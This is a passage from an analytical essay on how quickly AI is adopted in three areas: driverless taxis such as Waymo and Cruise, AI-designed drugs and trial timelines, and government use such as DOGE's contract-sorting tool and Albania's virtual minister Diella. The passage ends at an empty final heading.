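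These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less than the average driver on those streets. They don't cover freeways, where the cars have since had a lot of trouble. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to injure, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Fatal crashes are too rare to support a conclusion. Teoh and colleagues found none involving Waymo, but only about one would have been expected at the human rate of one per 45 million miles.

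Waymo publishes its own, longer record, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). An earlier version, covering 56 million miles, passed peer review.

The size of the reduction depends heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes 6.71 injury crashes per million miles of human driving, about five times the rate that Teoh and colleagues use. Correcting for unreported injuries raises the human rate by only about half. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from Waymo weighting the comparison towards the busy districts where its taxis spend most time. This adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the exact percentage less certain than the conclusion that Waymo's cars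 are safer than average.

### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman there, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without human drivers. It said the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The dispute was largely over whether Cruise had told officials about the dragging when it first described the accident. Within days Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

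Teoh and colleagues write that this accident and a 2018 crash, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. But the Cruise case is weaker evidence than it seems that one accident can outweigh good statistics, because outsiders could not check Cruise's statistics. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough for a police report, but could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not released the necessary mileage data. Officials who doubted the company's account of the accident also had less reason to rely on its other claims.

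Waymo has survived accidents that might have done similar damage. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Federal investigators opened a case, but the service continued. Waymo's public mileage may have helped, though the child was also hurt much less badly than the woman in San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive quotes the head of an association of state highway safety offices, who wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles instead of "a single viral video". Regulators can follow that advice and still act on particular faults. For example, the November order took Waymo off California's freeways but let it keep operating on ordinary streets.

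### Learning to drive and proving it

Waymo's record bears on the dispute about why driverless cars have taken so long. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay to the limits that safety puts on testing. The AI Futures Project attributes it to how inefficiently the cars' software learns from data, and notes that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice.

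A teenager who practices for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour drives 600 miles. Waymo's cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles without a human at the wheel and still entered closed construction zones. This comparison slightly overstates how quickly the teenager learns, because she has already had 16 years to learn what water and road signs are. An AI with the same general knowledge might need as little driving practice as she does.

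Proving that it drives safely would take far more driving than that. By the rule of thumb used for Utah's renewals, a company would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to be reasonably confident that its cars killed people no more often than human drivers do on these streets. If each car drove as much as Waymo's do in California, a fleet of 100 would need more than 21 years to cover that distance, and a fleet of 4,000 would need about six and a half months. The time therefore depends mostly on how many cars the public will accept before they are proven safe, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest on this point.

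The limit is less rigid than their two-decade estimate suggests. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so about 2 million miles without an injury crash would support the same conclusion about injuries. The fleet of 100 could drive that far in four months. Developers can also test software on recorded near misses and in simulation. How much this evidence should count is a matter of judgement, because a car that rarely causes small injuries might still have a fault that kills. Such a fault would be in every car, as regulators estimated the flooding defect was.

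### What a better driver would still wait for

Suppose a developer finished an AI tomorrow that drove as well as the best human in every situation. It would not have to pause to learn about construction zones, would need little help from remote staff, and might not need a detailed map. Waymo could return to freeways as soon as regulators were convinced, and open in cities that already allow its service. This would remove most of the delay that Waymo's engineers are trying to reduce today.

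The main limit would then be the number of cars. Waymo's planned growth to 20,000 vehicles adds about 14,000 a year. At that rate, building the 1.7 million cars needed for four cities would take over a century. Money and demand would speed this up, and faster production of robots to build the cars could too. A very capable AI might also avoid the problem by driving cars that people already own, though many lack the cameras and electronic controls it would need, and owners often keep a car for more than ten years.

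Contracts and permissions would also take time. Waymo's exclusive agreement with Uber in Austin and Atlanta lasts until January 2028. New York's legislators would still have to decide whether to allow driverless taxis, and the Los Angeles airport would still not have its train.

The new AI would also lack a safety record. The software Waymo has used so far drove the 271 million miles, and regulators would have to decide how much of that record should count for a different driver. Waymo already updates its software regularly without restarting its safety record, so regulators might count much of the record for a modest update. If an AI drove in an entirely new way, they would have reason to ask for new miles, starting with a small fleet.

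## New drugs and vaccines

Drug developers, like makers of driverless cars, have to show that a product is safe on a small scale before it can be widely used. But when an AI helps design a drug, regulators judge the drug rather than the AI, so the drug goes through the same tests as any other. Drug development therefore shows what happens when AI speeds up the thinking but the rules stay the same.

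### From a molecule to a medicine

A new drug usually starts with a target, most often a protein involved in a disease. Chemists design molecules that might act on the target, make and test them, and pick the best one as their candidate. Researchers then test the candidate in cells and animals to learn about doses and toxic effects. Biotility's *Drug Development Overview* points out that these tests cannot replace studies of how the drug behaves in people.

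The table gives the FDA's rough figures for the three phases of human trials, as collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The discovery time is the average at the drugmaker Novartis before it used AI heavily, according to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic*. The review time is the FDA's target once it has accepted an application.

| Stage | Purpose | Typical time | Share that go on | What faster thinking could shorten |
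|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Find a target and a molecule | 3 years | | Most of it, except making and testing samples |
| Animal tests | Find poisonous effects and a starting dose | Months or more | | Planning and analysis |
| Phase 1 (20–100 people) | Check safety and dose | Several months | 70% | Planning and analysis |
| Phase 2 (up to several hundred patients) | See whether the drug seems to work | Several months to 2 years | 33% | Choice of dose and patients |
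| Phase 3 (300–3,000 patients) | Compare it with the alternative | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | Little except paperwork |
| Review | Decide whether to approve it | 6 to 10 months | | Reading and writing |

A company develops its manufacturing process while the trials are under way. It makes small batches for the first trials, and by the time of the review it has to show that a factory can make the same product in large quantities. Companies usually put off building an expensive factory until they have good evidence that the drug works.

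The trials take longer than the table suggests. On average, about 20 months pass between the start of phase 1 and the start of phase 2, another 30 before phase 3 starts, and 31 more before the application. That makes 81 months, or nearly seven years, before the review begins. The usual estimate for the whole path, including laboratory work, is 10 to 15 years.

Most drug candidates never make it through clinical trials. Multiplying the FDA's three shares gives a success rate of 6% or 7%, while *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of computer and laboratory models of human organs, puts it at about 10%. The review also attributes roughly 75% of the cost of developing drugs to failures. If AI picked better candidates, companies would get more drugs from the same number of trials. But each successful drug would take as long as before,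 so patients waiting for a particular drug would benefit only if AI also shortened its development.

### Moderna's eleven months

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine went through all the stages in less than a year. It contains messenger RNA, a molecule that cells use as instructions for making one of the virus's proteins, so Moderna could design it from the virus's genetic sequence without a sample of the virus.

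| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Chinese scientists publish the sequence | |
| January 13 | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health fix the design | 2 |
| March 16 | First volunteer receives a dose | 63 |
| July 27 | Large trial begins | 133 |
| November 30 | Moderna reports the final result and applies for authorisation | 126 |
| December 18 | FDA authorises emergency use | 18 |

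The whole path took 342 days, two of them spent on design. If only the design time was compressible, then under the formula $N + C/k$ an infinitely fast designer would have cut the delay to 340 days, a saving of 0.6%.

One could reasonably count more of the delay as thinking. The FDA's 18-day review was mostly reading and discussion, and about three more weeks of paperwork and preparation passed between Moderna shipping the first batch and the first injection. Even if AI had eliminated both, the vaccine would still have taken about 300 days.

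Those two days were possible only because of years of earlier work. Scientists studying a related virus, MERS, had worked out how to hold the viral protein in the right shape, and Moderna had been developing RNA vaccines for other diseases. Once the sequence was out, faster design could have saved almost no time, but AI might have shortened those earlier years a great deal. AI would also matter more for a disease such as HIV, for which decades of attempts have not produced a working vaccine.

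The large saving came elsewhere. Moderna took 259 days, or eight and a half months, from the first dose to the application, compared with the usual average of 81 months. (The average covers drugs of all kinds, so the comparison is rough.) Institutions made that possible through a few decisions:

- They let the phases overlap. Phase 2 began on May 29, while researchers were still following the first volunteers from phase 1.
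- The American government paid early. It promised up to $483 million for development in April and about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses in August, months before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Since about two thirds of candidates fail in phase 2, a company spending its own money would be unwise to pay for a large trial and a factory so soon. The government took that risk.
- The FDA decided in 18 days instead of 6 to 10 months. It used an emergency authorisation, an authorised bypass of ordinary approval with a lower standard of evidence. Full approval came only in January 2022.

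The FDA also chose to keep some of the waiting. In October it told developers that it wanted at least half of the volunteers followed for at least two months after their last dose, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within that time. Faster computers would not have shortened this wait, though the FDA could have asked for only one month.

The large trial also finished quickly because so many people were catching the disease. Moderna gave half of about 30,000 volunteers the vaccine and the other half a placebo, then waited for some to fall ill in ordinary life. By the final count, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had COVID-19, so the vaccine had prevented about 94% of cases ($1 - 11/185$). If infections had been a tenth as common, researchers would have needed about ten times as long, or ten times as many volunteers, to be equally sure.

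The adoption lag continued even after authorisation. American states gave the first doses to health workers and nursing homes, and the vaccine was not open to every adult in the country until April 19, 2021, another 122 days later. Most of that wait was due to manufacturing and distribution.

### Rentosertib

Moderna's designers didn't need AI to work quickly, so the drug rentosertib is a better test of what AI adds. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. Rentosertib is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. Patients typically live three or four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs only slow the decline.

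Insilico's software identified TNIK, a protein that helps drive scarring, and generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months, then tested the drug on 78 healthy volunteers in a phase 1 trial.

In the phase 2a trial, doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to four groups of nearly equal size (*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*). One group took a placebo, and the others took 30 mg of the drug once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, all for 12 weeks on top of their usual medicines. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether patients could tolerate the drug. Side effects were about equally common in all four groups, including the placebo group (AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase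 2a Trial*), though a few patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium.

The more exciting result was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that patients on 60 mg gained an average of 98.4 mL, while those on the placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL. A gain is surprising in a disease that normally only gets worse. But each group had about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could account for much of the difference, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years.

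The next trial should settle most of this. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient in phase 3 had received the drug. The trial will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals for 52 weeks and compare how fast their lung capacity declines. Its lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions", which is about as long as a patient diagnosed this autumn can expect to live.

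Insilico had its candidate in early 2021 after 18 months of discovery, so if Xu is right, rentosertib will have taken 10 or 11 years from target to approval, compared with the usual 10 to 15. If discovery had taken three years, Novartis's old average, the total would have been about 12 years. AI therefore seems to have saved about an eighth of that time, and a tool that designed the drug in an afternoon would have saved about a quarter.

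### Zasocitinib and the record so far

Another drug, zasocitinib, is further along. It is a daily pill for psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly patches on the skin, and the drugmaker Takeda bought it from Nimbus for $4 billion. In the two main phase 3 trials, 61% and 52% of patients on zasocitinib saw their psoriasis improve by at least 90% after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on a placebo (Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026)). In a direct comparison with a rival pill, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of over 35% of patients, more than 2.5 times the rival's rate, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

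It would probably be the first approved drug that people commonly call AI-designed, but the label is doubtful. Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed standard for how much AI must be involved for a drug to qualify. The rival pill acts on the same protein, so Nimbus was using its software to find a better molecule for a target other scientists had already shown to matter.

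So far, AI seems to be best at designing molecules that behave well in the body, which is mostly what phase 1 trials test. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, reports that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only about 40% passed phase 2, close to the usual rate. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps the patient, so a well-made molecule aimed at the wrong protein will fail. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a larger advantage in phase 2, with a success rate of 45% against 29% across the industry. Both samples are small enough that the advantage in phase 2 could be due to chance.

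There have also been clear failures. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a drug for the nerve disease ALS that the company Verge Genomics found with AI but that didn't get past an early trial. Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug company owned by Alphabet, has raised at least $7.7 billion without testing a drug in people.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei thinks AI could still transform medicine within a decade, though his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* accepts most of the obstacles that slow rentosertib down. Amodei, who was a biologist before he worked on AI, asks what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator built around the essay, lists his five answers: experiments take time, some questions require data nobody has, some systems are too complex to predict, people and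 their laws stand in the way, and physical laws can't be changed. In biology, the first three are closely connected. Cells need days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and the results are often too messy to show what caused what.

His argument that decades of progress would still fit into a few years goes roughly like this:

1. A small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.
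2. Cleverness limits how fast scientists make these discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, frequently on small budgets. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR, and took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.
3. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so a large population of AI scientists could work on them in parallel.
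4. AI could therefore make them at least ten times as fast, and biology would advance by 50 to 100 years in 5 to 10.

Amodei doubts that AI could do a century's work in one year, because scientists would still have to repeat some experiments and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. He expects AI to gradually work around the other limits, for example by replacing animal experiments with better tests on cells.

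The second step is fairly convincing about discoveries but doesn't show that they would reach patients. Scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR, one of the best tools biology has ever had, could cut DNA wherever they chose, but regulators didn't approve the first medicine based on it until late 2023. Science also improved enormously between 1950 and 2010, while the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about 80-fold. Drugmakers had already found many of the easy drugs and regulators had raised their standards, so the decline doesn't show that knowledge is useless. It does suggest that the rest of the system can offset large gains in understanding.

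Amodei answers that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. He argues that approval can be much quicker when a drug works very well, and he thinks about one year from start to finish is realistic. His example is the COVID-19 vaccines, which he says took nine months (correct if counted from the first dose) and "arguably should have been approved in ~2 months".

Trials average 81 months and review takes another 10, so there is time for only one attempt at a cure in 5 to 10 years, and about nine in ten attempts fail. If trials and review took one year in total, there would be time for several attempts, and each failure could inform the next. Two months would be harder to defend. Moderna's volunteers had their second dose four weeks after the first, and it needed another two weeks to take full effect, so only about three weeks would remain to find out whether the vaccine worked.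 Researchers could do that by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, or regulators could accept a rise in antibodies as proof, but either would require a decision about acceptable risk, which greater intelligence alone can't settle.

On the forum LessWrong, some readers of Amodei's essay found him too cautious. One asked how anybody could be confident that a bottleneck is unavoidable when AI could put more thought into it than all of civilisation has so far. Another suggested that robots could speed up laboratory experiments at least tenfold. They may well be right about laboratory work. Avoiding human trials would require a simulation accurate enough to show regulators what a drug will do to a patient. Regulators would first want to compare its predictions with the results of real trials. Starting with thousands of old trials would save a lot of time, but a simulation that fits the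 results for old drugs might still be wrong about a new kind.

### How small a trial could be

Amodei has a good statistical point about strong drugs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual level of significance, a trial needs about

$$n = 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

patients in each group, where $\Delta$ is the difference the drug makes and $\sigma$ measures how much patients vary anyway. Because the ratio is squared, a drug four times as effective needs a trial one sixteenth as large.

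Zasocitinib, for example, is a strong drug. If 61% of patients improve greatly on the pill and 5% on a placebo, the formula gives about a dozen patients per group to show that it works. It would take about 70 per group to show that the pill clears the skin more often than its rival, at 35% against 14%. Yet Takeda reports results from nearly 3,000 patients.

The main reason to treat so many people is safety. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, says that phase 3 provides most of the evidence on safety, because larger and longer studies are more likely to reveal rare or delayed effects. By the rule of thumb used for Utah's renewals, if a dozen patients had no serious side effects, the risk could still be as high as one in four. With 3,000 patients, the limit is one in 1,000. Even Moderna's trial, with about 15,000 people in the vaccine group, could only rule out harms more common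 than about one in 5,000. In June 2021, after millions of doses, the FDA added a warning about heart inflammation, which the vaccine causes rarely and mostly in young men.

A stronger drug therefore shortens the time a trial needs to measure benefit, but the time needed to detect harm stays about the same. The amount of safety evidence needed depends on the disease. People with a fatal lung disease might reasonably accept a drug that 300 patients have taken for a year, but people with itchy skin probably should not. Amodei's one-year path looks most plausible for strong drugs against deadly diseases, which also matter most to him.

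AI could still save time inside the trials. Sanofi told CNA that it had used AI to predict the right dose of its asthma drug lunsekimig from earlier data, which let it skip a dose-selection study and save at least a year. The speedup in the laboratory is larger. At Novo Nordisk, the number of rounds of designing, making and testing a molecule has fallen from about eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four, which would cut the total from 64 weeks to 12. These are the companies' accounts of their own success, but one would expect AI to speed up design work more than trials with patients.

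### Surrogates and the FDA's own AI

A surrogate is an early measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about, such as tumour size instead of survival. If AI could find surrogates that reliably predict survival, some trials would be years shorter. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial already uses a surrogate, measuring lung capacity instead of deaths.

The FDA accepts some surrogates but remains wary of them. In November 2026 it refused to approve ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug, because the trial had not shown that patients lived longer (BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*). The drug had delayed tumour growth, but the FDA did not accept this as sufficient proof. To convince the FDA that a new surrogate works, researchers need patients whose final outcomes they know, and for a slow disease they may have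 to wait for those outcomes. Old trials and health records would also help if they include the right measurements.

Regulators can also use AI. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a tool based on a language model, to summarise reports of side effects, compare documents and write code. In December it added agents that can carry out multi-step tasks. Staff choose whether to use the agents and remain responsible for decisions. Some staff told CNN in 2025 that Elsa had cited studies that didn't exist, so they have reason to check its output. The FDA and its European counterpart have since issued ten principles for companies that use AI in drug development, and the FDA has received more than 1,500 submissions that involve AI, according to PYMNTS.

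Faster reading would save little time overall, because review is a small part of drug development. If AI cut a ten-month review to nothing, a drug that would have taken twelve years would take a little over eleven. The FDA has also tried to speed up reviews by giving some drugs priority. Under a voucher scheme that began in 2025, it aimed to decide within one or two months on drugs it considered important to the country. A later commissioner can reverse such changes. By November 2026 the scheme was reportedly winding down, after the commissioner who created it had left.

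### If ten times as many drugs arrive

Review could become a much bigger part of the delay if AI produced many more candidates. In his 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei worried that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up" because it wasn't built for so many drugs. He wants the FDA to approve drugs faster, and argues that rules written for drugs that barely work are a poor fit for drugs with clear benefits. Ultimately, he worries less about rich countries, where the profit from a good drug tends to overcome regulation, than about poor countries that might not get the drugs at all. Anthropic is now developing drugs itself, so it would gain from faster approvals, though he could still be right about the backlog.

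The number of AI-enabled drug candidates in human trials has not surged yet. Researchers counted 129 in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who helped compile the count, told CNA that he expects a sharp rise within three years but doesn't think regulators will approve the drugs any sooner, because of bottlenecks in trials and review.

AI can ease the reviewers' part of such a backlog by reading for them. Finding enough patients would be harder. Insilico Medicine is using 47 hospitals to recruit 320 people, or about seven per hospital. Testing ten such drugs at once would take 3,200 patients with the same disease, and nearly all of them could join only one trial at a time. AI could search hospital records for people who qualify, and trials could share a placebo group so that fewer are needed. But each patient still has to agree, and someone with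 three years to live may not want to spend one of them on a placebo. Companies would have to choose which drugs to test, and AI that predicted failures would then be more valuable than AI that designed more molecules.

Vaccines also depend on healthy people's trust, and speed can reduce it. In May 2020, 72% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they would definitely or probably get a COVID-19 vaccine. By September the figure was 51%, and most people were more worried that approval would come too fast than too slowly. It rose to 60% in late November, after the first results from the large trials, though the election and other events in those months may also have contributed. Even after trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, 40% of adults remained reluctant, and they would have had much less evidence if regulators had authorised the vaccine in two months.

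## AI brought into government from the top

A president or prime minister can give officials orders, and so might bring AI into use much faster than drug companies and taxi operators, which have to wait for officials. Two leaders tried in 2025. US President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary cost-cutting body whose engineers used AI to pick out contracts and regulations to cancel. Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a minister who would award public contracts without corruption. By November 2026, DOGE had closed, and Albanian officials were still preparing the procurement system in which Diella would work.

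### Sorting veterans' contracts

In February 2025 Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, joined DOGE's team there on March 17. The next day he wrote a tool to sort the contracts. It gave a language model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract, with instructions to spare direct patient care and to label services the VA could do without as "munchable". ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, later obtained the code and showed it to experts.

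The tool could save a great deal of reading, since a person reading 250 words a minute would need about six years of full-time work to read the opening pages of 76,000 contracts. Lavingia says he spent his first week downloading and analysing contracts.

The results were poor. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued more than a thousand at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were in public databases. According to ProPublica, the tool marked an internet connection as "munchable" because the connection was "multiple layers removed" from patient care. In another case, the model's output described a service as essential to accurate medical records but still recommended cancelling it.

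A better model would avoid some of these mistakes. The VA's models were outdated even then, and a current one could read the whole contract and look up its value. But the instructions also left out which contracts the law requires and how the VA works. An AI could read some of that in statutes. The rest, such as whether a particular hospital has anyone who could take over a contractor's job, is known mostly to the staff.

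Lavingia gave his list to VA employees, and both he and the VA say that people reviewed contracts before anyone cancelled them. The department cancelled nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica found at least two dozen of them on the AI's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Outsiders can't tell how much the AI's label influenced those decisions, because the VA has not explained them. ProPublica reported that two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

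Human review is a safeguard only if reviewers have enough time. Before Lavingia arrived, VA staff who wanted to save a contract sometimes had a few hours to respond and a limit of 255 characters. Spending two hours on each of the 2,000 flagged contracts would have taken one person two years of full-time work.

### Repealing a rule

DOGE also built an AI tool to choose regulations for repeal. According to the Washington Post's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* (2025), DOGE estimated in a presentation that about 100,000 of roughly 200,000 federal regulations could be eliminated, and set a deadline of January 2026. The housing department had already used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. An employee there said the tool had misread the law in several places. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

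After an agency chooses a rule to repeal, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires it to publish the proposed repeal, consider public comments and explain its final decision. These steps can take a long time, as they did in a well-known repeal from 1981, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wanted to drop a requirement that new cars have either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically.

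| Date | Step | What AI could shorten | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1981 | The government reopens the question | Legal and technical analysis | The choice of policy |
| April 1981 | The agency proposes a repeal | Drafting | Official approval and publication |
| April to October 1981 | The public comments and attends hearings | Sorting and summarising comments | Time for people to respond |
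| October 1981 | The agency repeals the requirement and gives its reasons | Drafting, including answers to comments | An official's judgement and signature |
| June 1982 | An appeals court overturns the repeal | Legal research and briefs | The court's timetable and the judges' deliberation |
| June 1983 | The Supreme Court also rejects the agency's reasons | Legal research and briefs | The court's timetable and the judges' deliberation |

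The agency took about six and a half months from proposal to repeal, and the courts took another 20. If AI had done all the agency's work instantly, with 60 days still allowed for public comment, the total would have fallen from about 26 months to 22. The Act sets no minimum comment period, though agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days. Important rules now also go through a White House review that can take up to 90 days.

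Better reasoning might have saved more time than faster drafting. The agency argued that the requirement would do little good because carmakers planned to meet it in about 99% of cars with automatic belts that owners could easily detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court objected that the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags. A good AI reviewer would probably have noticed this omission in minutes. The agency could have explained why it rejected airbags, or kept the requirement. Opponents might still have sued, but with a weaker case. An AI that misreads the law has the opposite effect, since an agency that loses in court may have to start again.

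There are also legal ways to move faster. A repeal normally takes effect during a lawsuit unless a court suspends it, so litigation often delays a final ruling on the repeal more than it delays the repeal. An agency may also skip public comment for "good cause". In April 2025 Trump told agencies to use that exception to repeal rules they considered unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. This is an attempt at an authorised bypass, but a president can't guarantee its success because judges decide whether the cause is good enough. Congress could remove the comment requirement altogether.

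### What DOGE left behind

DOGE's staff needed access to government databases, and courts slowed them down. In March 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred them from Social Security Administration records, which include bank details and medical histories. She later issued a longer-lasting injunction and ordered them to delete data they had taken. On June 6, less than three months after the first order, the Supreme Court lifted the restriction while the case continued, according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Initiative Shuts Down* (2026).

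The effort to combine personal data from different agencies may be DOGE's most lasting result. Public Radio East's *The DOGE mindset is still central to the Trump administration's agenda* (2025) reports that the effort survived legal challenges and now serves immigration enforcement. Some of the resulting checks have wrongly flagged American citizens. Courts can therefore let an administration move quickly before anyone knows whether the results are accurate.

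DOGE eventually claimed savings of about $215 billion, far short of the $2 trillion in spending cuts that Musk had first aimed for, and government auditors could not fully verify the figure (People Matters' *After a year of federal workforce cuts, Elon Musk's DOGE shuts down* (2026)). More than 260,000 federal employees left in 2025, mostly through measures that need no AI, such as early retirement, layoffs and a hiring freeze. Agencies then advertised more than 104,000 jobs in the first five months of 2026, and some reinstated people after finding that the cuts had affected critical work.

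The central organisation had broken up months before its official end on July 4, 2026. Some of its staff took permanent jobs in the agencies, and the White House budget director said there would be no final report. More than a dozen lawsuits were still pending. In September, Raw Story's *Trump admin risks fresh mess as ex-DOGE staffers roll out new initiative* (2026) relayed a report that former DOGE staff were working on another AI project, but gave little evidence of what the project would do.

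Cutting staff can also make AI harder to supervise. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture no longer thinks the department can keep a person checking its AI. If other agencies are in the same position, they will have to use AI less or trust it more, whether or not it has become more reliable.

### Albania's virtual minister

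Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The national IT agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September Rama announced that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. The government gave no details of how people would supervise it.

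Diella's legal position was much more modest. The president's decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that Diella has no ministry building, staff or budget of its own.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees, arguing that the president had created a new kind of ministry without legal authority. The court rejected the request in October 2026, mostly on procedural grounds. It found that the decrees gave instructions to one person, Rama, and set no general rule that the court could review. It also found that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers.

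The court's reasons, published in November, nevertheless describe Diella as a platform for processing data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently (Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026)). Under the court's reasoning, AI cannot create public powers or take them over from an official, who remains responsible for what the AI does. Rama therefore won the case partly because the court did not see Diella as the minister he had announced. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

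There is no public evidence that Diella has decided a tender. A government video credits it with more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 stamped documents (24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026)), but these are services for citizens. In September 2026 the head of the procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. The court case doesn't explain this delay, because the decrees stayed in force throughout. AI could also have sped up the writing of the specifications, so some of the year's delay was avoidable.

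Prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella on suspicion that its managers rigged tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group. They had charged the director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. The case still shows why tenders might be rigged even if the AI evaluating them works correctly. An official who wants a particular firm to win can write the requirements so that only that firm qualifies, and an AI that applied those requirements perfectly would choose it.

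On November 17 Rama presented a new system of centralised procurement (Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026)). AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will keep a file on each business so firms don't have to collect the same papers for every bid (Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*). Rama also announced a second AI, Gjoni, for particular procurement processes. He said anyone with doubts could check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning" (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). The original plan was to replace officials' decisions. The plan now looks much more like integration, though Rama still says he wants AI to run procurement entirely.

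### From an answer to a decision

An AI's answer becomes a public decision only when someone with legal authority adopts it. Lavingia could label a contract, but he relied on VA officials to end it. Leaders can grant only the authority they have. Utah's officials could waive medical rules for Doctronic because the state legislature had passed a law allowing it. Trump could order agencies to admit DOGE's engineers, but an executive order can't repeal the laws that govern rulemaking and personal data.

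Officials also have to give reasons for their decisions, and AI can only partly help with that. It can assemble evidence and write a clear explanation in seconds. But American courts judge an agency by the reasons it had when it acted, and generally reject better ones that its lawyers think of later. If an official approves a list she hasn't had time to understand, the AI's explanation may not describe why she approved it. To adopt the AI's reasons as her own, she would have to read them first.

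Finally, staff have to carry out the decision and the people affected have to comply. A firm that loses a tender can appeal, and if enough losers think the system is rigged, the appeals could take longer than the old procedure. Rama seems to expect something like this, since he said the losers would at first want to "check every single page of the process".

### Would people accept an AI's decision?

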